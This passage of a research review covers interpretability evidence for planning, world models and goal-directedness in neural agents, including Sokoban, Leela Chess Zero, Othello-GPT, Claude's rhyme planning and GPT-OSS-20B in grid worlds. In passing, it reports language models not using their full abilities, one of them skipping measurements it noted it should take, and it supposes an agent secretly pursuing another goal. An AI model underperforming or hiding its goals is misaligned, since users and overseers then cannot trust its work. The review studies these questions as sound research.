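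| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of editing | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Three of the four probes could predict something about the future, but editing what they read hardly changed the network's behaviour. Decoding a plan is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. The fourth probe, which read the plan for the boxes, predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, and editing that plan often changed the move. The network also tended to recover from bad edits. It avoided pushing boxes into places where they would get stuck, and when the researchers stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

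### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Every step slightly reduces its reward, so we would expect training to remove this habit. Taufeeque and colleagues think the habit survives because it gives the network time to finish its plan.

Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. The box plan is less accurate when a circle begins than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68. The plan then improves faster, by 0.96 points a step compared with 0.60. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

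The most convincing test replaced each circle the agent walked with the same number of thinking steps, in which the network ran without moving the agent. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 further steps. So the circles helped mostly by giving the network more time to compute. Some circles may still be accidental, because many brought no more improvement than ordinary steps.

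### How the network builds its plan

Probes show that the network has a plan but not how the network forms it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that process in the network's weights.

Each of the three layers has 32 grids of activations, called channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and found that 59 of them store movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. Another 16 channels hold the next action or the positions of things on the board, mainly targets, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

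To check these labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 movement channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the movement channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

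They also edited the channels directly. Changes to the box channels produced the intended action 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the best result with probes. Changes to the next-action channels succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, but this is little evidence of planning, since those channels only pass on a decision.

The network draws a route with kernels, which are small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and a target is in column 6. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network does this as follows:

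1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets put a positive value in the "box right" channel at column 2, next to the start of the route, and at column 5, next to its end.
2. A forward kernel uses the value at column 2 to raise the value at column 3. A backward kernel uses the value at column 5 to raise the value at column 4.
3. The two parts meet, and the channel now holds the whole route.

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. The network adds negative values at walls and targets, which stops routes from growing past them.

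Negative values also remove bad routes. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along it through the same kernels, and the route fades, leaving room for another. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on a 20 by 20 level in which the network first follows a dead end. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the dead end no longer faded and the network drew a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change protected a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9 per cent for channels that store the next ten or so moves, which also receive negative values for other reasons.

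One reason is that when two routes leave the same square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't suppress each other in this way, so the network can store a later push from a square while an earlier one in another direction is still pending.

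Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained separately, although the pattern of competition was clear in most but not all of them. They also used their understanding of the kernels to improve the first network. On boards larger than those it had trained on, its routes faded with distance, and it failed on zigzag levels bigger than 15 by 15. Strengthening the relevant kernels by a factor of 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

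### In what sense the kernels are a world model

The extension kernels do a small part of what a world model does. A push to the right moves a box one column to the right, and the forward "right" kernel moves activation by the same amount. The negative values at walls encode the rule that a box can't go there. Since the network applies each kernel at every square, it doesn't have to learn these facts separately for each part of the board.

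Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. A full transition function would give the whole board after any action, but the kernels trace the path of one box at a time, and nobody has found a place where the network stores the complete board that would result from a push. The researchers also can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

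It is less clear whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans by their predicted results. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, although they had low confidence in this result. The competition between routes that they described in 2025 looks more like search. The strength of a route works partly like a value, because targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them.

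But this value differs from the reward. The network loses 0.1 for every step, so it ought to prefer short routes. In one test, the researchers gave it two partial routes for a box, one of 13 squares and the other of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they join up sooner, without representing their length as a penalty.

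This network meets Bush and colleagues' criteria for planning because it forms routes, its actions depend on them, and it drops routes that its kernels extend into a wall. But the kernels that contain its world model, the information about moves, also carry out the planning. Engineers therefore couldn't replace either the model or the planner and leave the other unchanged, as they can when a planner uses a separate simulator.

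### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because an opponent moves too. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves, with the search removed. The network has 15 layers and processes each position once, yet it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

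Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which rules of thumb wouldn't be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves.

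If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations at one square and one layer from the changed board into the run on the original board. If Leela's confidence in the correct move fell, the activations that were replaced held information used to choose that move.

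The researchers chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, because a change that affected both might have disrupted only a simple rule that the networks share.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds. If *p* is the probability that Leela gives the correct move, its log odds are:

*ln(p / (1 − p))*

In the tenth layer, changing the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the square where the first move would land and the altered square, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

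They also found a route by which the information reaches the first move. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information between squares, and one in the twelfth layer often carries this information from the third move's square to the first's. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a larger effect than blocking all the head's other 4,095 connections at once.

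Other heads follow the way pieces move, and are Leela's closest counterpart to the Sokoban kernels. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. Blocking the heads for the piece making the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles with further moves to come. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little. So Leela seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

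A probe could also identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. But the opponent's reply had little effect in the patching experiments, which is strange if Leela works through the moves in order. The reply may usually have been too obvious to matter. The puzzles were also unusual, because the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. These replies typically captured a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker when the squares differed.

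*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles. Patching suggested that Leela also uses the fifth and seventh moves, though the effect depended heavily on which moves shared a square, and probes could barely detect the seventh. Probes also found some information about the opponent's replies that patching had missed. Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play, but Cruz looked for others in 609 puzzles with an alternative solution. Disrupting the squares in one line often made Leela switch to the other. This suggests it considers both lines, which is closer to search.

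### Finding a solution and not playing it

Leela can find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final move-choosing stage to its earlier layers to see which move each would have played. Later layers generally played better, but in some puzzles an earlier layer had the right move and the final output didn't.

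Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela had to get the first move wrong but find the rest of the solution once the correct first move had been played. About 46 per cent of the solutions ended in checkmate. When they repeated the patching, blocking and probing experiments, they found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was apparently still working.

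Most of the correct moves were attacks, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent of them, Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they adjusted the activations against that preference, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Almost any push towards attacking might have recovered some of the solutions, since most were attacks, but the result is still good evidence that this preference was suppressing them.

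These puzzles resemble the overtrained rats that knew what a lever produced and pressed it anyway. Leela has a separate output that estimates its chance of winning, and in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move Leela chose. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela isn't given those later positions when it chooses. But a network can evidently look ahead and still act on some other basis.

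### Othello and rhyme

Two well-known results about language models each provide only some of the evidence for planning. In one, Kenneth Li and co-authors trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board. Probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations, and when the researchers edited those activations, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

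This is strong evidence for a state representation that the model uses. Othello-GPT must also have learned something about what moves do, since it has to work out the board from a list of them. But it only has to predict a legal next move, which doesn't require comparing where different moves would lead. Jenner and colleagues contrast Othello-GPT with Leela, which receives the current board as input and represents moves that nobody has made yet.

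The other result comes from a 2025 study at the AI company Anthropic, in which Jack Lindsey and co-authors examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented rhyming words that could end it. When the researchers suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

The model had therefore chosen the line's ending in advance and written towards it, which is a plan in a fairly ordinary sense. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted the consequences of different lines and compared them. Writing a line to fit a chosen ending might only require knowing which words go well together. The result also doesn't give general rules like the Sokoban kernels, because explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, as Taufeeque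 and colleagues point out.

### Whether the evidence is circular

Most of these studies rely on interventions. Researchers edit an activation that they believe represents some fact, then check whether the agent responds as it should if the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using such evidence to establish a world model can be circular. The earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that responds well to a wide enough range of changes must already have a causal model, so anyone who assumes the agent will respond this way has assumed what the experiment was meant to show.

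Richens and colleagues also think it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in each, because researchers choose what a probe should look for and train it to find that.

One reply is that the test isn't circular in any obvious way, because researchers can check for a consistent response instead of assuming one. Often they don't find one, and even a promising representation can fail. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's planned direction in Sokoban, they changed its action only 7.1 per cent of the time, even though the probe predicted that direction fairly well.

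This answers part of the worry, but a successful intervention may still show less than it seems to. If a passenger changes "turn left" to "turn right" on a driver's list of directions, the driver will turn right, and we learn nothing about whether the driver has a map. Likewise, the edits by Bush and colleagues show that the Sokoban network follows its stored routes, but not that it worked them out from a model of the game.

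The wall experiment is better evidence on that point because the researchers predicted a mistake, that the network would plan to push a box through a wall. A competent agent with a good model would never plan that, so the prediction didn't assume competence. They based it on how they thought the kernels used negative values. The kernels also give evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's responses, since anyone can compare their weights with the rules of Sokoban, although this comparison relies on channel labels that came partly from watching what the agent did.

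Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices, without using probes. They acknowledge that this method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that probes may then succeed. This could happen with Leela's forgotten puzzles, where someone who saw only its moves would conclude that it had overlooked a checkmate that one of its earlier layers had found.

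## Measuring goal-directedness against what an agent believes and can do

It is even harder to tell from an agent's actions what it is trying to do than what it knows, because a failure usually has several possible explanations. Suppose a man sets out to post a letter and misses the noon collection. He may not have cared whether he caught it, thought it was at one o'clock, or been unable to walk fast enough. Success would be ambiguous too, since he might just have happened to pass the postbox on his way to lunch.

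To learn about an agent's goal, we need a principle that connects it to the agent's beliefs and abilities. An obvious one is that an agent pursuing a goal does whatever its beliefs imply will best achieve that goal, as far as its abilities allow. This is Newell's principle of rationality with an allowance for skill. We can measure goal-directedness by how closely an agent conforms to this principle, provided we can identify the agent's beliefs and abilities separately.

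### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. To take what he called the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly (summarised in jbkjr's 2021 online post, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*). We don't need this stance for a rock sliding down a slope, because the laws of motion predict the rock very well, but it is often the only practical way to predict a person.

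MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and can tell whether some cheese is to its left or its right. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is, we need to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, without assuming that such a mouse never makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that obtains a given amount of utility on average. For a single decision, this gives action *a* the probability:

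*p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / (sum of exp(βU) over all available actions)*

*U(a)* is the expected utility of the action, and *β* represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better one. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. We pick the *β* that best predicts the real mouse and compare the result with random guessing among the *n* available actions:

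*goal-directedness = average of ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)*

If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the formula with *β* = ln 2 gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8, which matches the mouse's behavior exactly. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing it is ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.

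A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, but note that we could give the mouse a negative score instead.

An agent's scores add up over its decisions, so the measure is best understood as an amount of evidence. Success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying when more routes lead to it. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a corner of a small grid without falling off a cliff. As the goal widened from one square to two, three and then four, the best policy's score for its actual reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9.

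They also searched for the utility function over the agent's positions that best predicted its behaviour. In this version the scores hardly changed, staying between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as though it wanted only those.

The score depends heavily on what the agent's goals can be about. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards states of the environment. But if an investigator doesn't think to include the cheese in those states, even a mouse that is trying hard to get it may seem to have no goal.

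Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticise both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and attempts to find goals inside a system, and would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. They are right that an agent has no single score that is independent of the investigator's choices. But this may not matter much, since a score could still be objective once those choices are fixed, just as a town's distance is a fact once we say where we are measuring from. Dennett similarly denied that there is a fact about whether something is an agent that holds for every observer, but he thought there was an objective answer to how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour from a given point of view.

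A more serious problem is that the measure ignores the mouse's beliefs and uses the real effects of its actions instead of the effects it expects. Suppose the mouse has a cold, and its nose points it the wrong way half the time. It runs eagerly to where it thinks the cheese is, but it reaches the cheese only half the time, so it scores zero. A score of 0.19 is similarly ambiguous, because it could come from a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese or a skilful one that isn't very hungry.

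### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem of skill by comparing an agent with itself. They define goal-directedness on a task as:

*GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)*

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

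In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can using two blocks from a set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. Suppose there are four blocks. Two chosen at random would make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest would make one of 17 cm. If the model could average 16.8 cm by measuring carefully but averages only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is the 1.2 cm it gained over random choice divided by the 1.8 cm it could have gained, or 0.67. The gap between 16.8 and 17 cm doesn't lower its score, because the model isn't able to close it.

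To estimate the 16.8, Everitt and colleagues separately asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

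Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, although both still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

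The scores differed clearly from success rates. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could follow building instructions almost perfectly when tested on that alone, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

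Another explanation is that models get worse as conversations get longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through each part of a task in a single conversation. The models usually did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length wasn't the main cause.

The estimate of ability is the weak point because it also comes from behaviour. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, it will look less able than it is, and its goal-directedness score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this, but it doesn't show that the models did their best on the short tasks. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model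 that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead.

### A language model in a grid world

Neither measure involves looking inside the agent to find out what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model receives a grid written in symbols that show walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It reasons in writing, then moves one square up, down, left or right.

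Each grid had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from completely open to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They counted a move as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal.

The agent made more mistakes as the task got harder. It always moved correctly in open grids but only 66.6 per cent of the time in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it didn't seem to rely on habits such as preferring to go right.

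Arghal and colleagues then added keys. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were correct. In a second set, they removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were incorrect, but 75 per cent of those were towards the key.

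A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without the key (71.4 per cent compared with 75.5), although slightly more of its moves were correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key attracted the agent. This is plausible, but they don't report how often it took that route when there was no key on it.

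They suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in its instructions. The agent might also have sometimes falsely believed that there was a door, because the instructions explained how doors work and stressed that it must collect the key before opening one. We can't tell from the moves alone whether an agent likes keys or thinks it needs them.

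### Decoding the agent's map

To find out what the agent believed about each grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations from just before it started to reason. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. In 11 by 11 grids it was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. It found most goals, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. The decoded map was therefore blurred, but roughly right about the positions of the agent and its goal.

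Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on both the true map and the decoded map. If the agent makes a wrong move that would have been right on the decoded map, it may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of the grid.

| Grid size | Moves correct on the true map | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
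| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. The share was lowest in full mazes, at 37.4 per cent. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

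But the agent's moves don't fit the decoded map better than the true one, as they should if the agent believed the decoded map. Working back from the percentages, about 9 moves in 100 fitted only the true map in the smallest grids, and about 1 fitted only the decoded map. In the largest grids, about 13 in 100 fitted only the true map and about 13 fitted only the decoded one. The agent evidently knew things about the small grids that the probe didn't recover. We would also need to know how many of the agent's mistakes would fit a map with random errors of the same size, since some would fit by luck.

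Arghal and colleagues think the problem arose because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions for each, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true map. They may be right, but a move has more chances to fit when there are more candidate positions, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

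A simpler explanation is that the agent could still consult the grid, since its description remained in the prompt while the model reasoned. The activations just before reasoning may have held only a first impression, in which case the decoded map is not a complete record of what the agent believed when it moved. The agent also had little opportunity to form false beliefs, because it could see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues had tried hiding parts of it, but GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls and went back to known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly. The researchers kept the whole grid visible so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of goal-directedness.

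### Plans before and after reasoning

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next moves, up to ten at a time. It had to produce them all at once, so that it couldn't use earlier predictions to guess later ones.

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

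Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and longer sequences of moves harder. It also made the map harder to decode, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a broad picture of the grid and a rough route, then narrows its focus to the next move. However, the distance to the goal became easier to decode, with the probe's average error falling from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after it.

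The evidence for a long plan is thin. The decoder got the first five moves right only about once in 14 attempts, and random guessing is an easy baseline to beat when routes often continue in a straight line. A decoder trained on the grid itself would have been a better comparison. Arghal and colleagues checked whether larger decoders did better, as we would expect if the decoder were solving the grid on its own. The middle-sized decoder did best overall, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

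### What the probes leave open

A probe can read information that an agent hardly uses, as happened with the planned direction in the Sokoban network. The agent here could also be making little use of the information in the decoded maps. Even a perfect match between the maps and the agent's moves wouldn't rule this out, because both could depend separately on the grid in the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test this. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. In a control where both grids had the same best move, copying left all 144 answers unchanged,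 so the procedure didn't simply disrupt the model.

These results don't locate the agent's beliefs. Copying every layer where the model reads the grid is almost the same as giving it a different grid, and copying every layer just before the answer may only replace the answer. The single-layer results also don't show that the map is unused, because the model may store the same information in many layers.

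A more informative experiment would change only the decoded position of the goal. If the agent then walked to the false position, we would know that it was acting on that belief. Devaluation tests in rats are similar, but they change the value of an outcome instead of a belief about its location. Without such an experiment, the study supports the modest claim that the agent's activations contain rough information about its goal and that most of its moves are consistent with pursuing it.

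### Behaviour in new situations

Even if we know an agent's goal and everything it has done, we may be unable to predict what it will do when its surroundings change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that favour the observer: the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, the observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

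In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure is either at a certain level, as it is for two in five of them, or not. Treatment A cures 40 per cent of patients and B cures 60 per cent, so the system learns to choose B. Then the patients start taking a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree exactly on everything observed so far but disagree about what happens next:

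| | Treatment A cures | Treatment B cures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The agent will keep choosing B if it believes the first model and switch to A if it believes the second. At least one of the models is wrong, but we can't tell from the agent's past behaviour which one it believes. If it then chooses the worse treatment, an observer might conclude that it has stopped trying to cure people, when its goal is unchanged and it was wrong about causes all along.

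Sometimes we can still rule out a choice. Let *z* be the blood pressure that the second drug produces. In a simple case like this one, the advantage that the agent sees in B over A, as a difference in cure rates, satisfies:

*advantage of B ≥ P_B(z and cured) + P_A(z and not cured) − 1*

Here *P_B* refers to the patients who received B before the change, and *P_A* to those who received A. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so A could still look better to the agent. But suppose that 90 per cent of the patients on B already had blood pressure *z* and recovered, and 60 per cent of those on A already had blood pressure *z* and didn't recover. The advantage of B would then be at least 0.5, so we could be sure that the agent wouldn't choose A. We can predict an agent's choices better from its past behaviour when the new situation resembles ones it has often met.

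Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, we can't rule out any choice. The same is true if the agent is secretly pursuing another goal and we know nothing about how that goal relates to the one we have in mind.

Rohin Shah made a more general objection in a comment on jbkjr's post. If calling something an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour so far, we have no reason yet to expect the stance to predict its behaviour in new circumstances. Shah was thinking of arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which depend on what a system would do in an unprecedented situation. He thought these arguments need other support, such as details of how a system works or what kinds of behaviour its training tends to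 produce.

jbkjr replied that we could require the attributed goals and beliefs to predict behaviour in new situations as well. To build such a description, we would have to make assumptions about how the system works, so that the description mirrors what actually causes its behaviour. Shah agreed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measure, which shows only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations they tested. They suggest that changing an agent's environment might separate its true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

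The grids with keys are a small example of this. The agent fetched the key every time in grids with a locked door, so an observer who had seen only those grids could have predicted its behaviour just as well by supposing that it wanted the key for its own sake. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent did not pick up the key in 83 per cent of runs.
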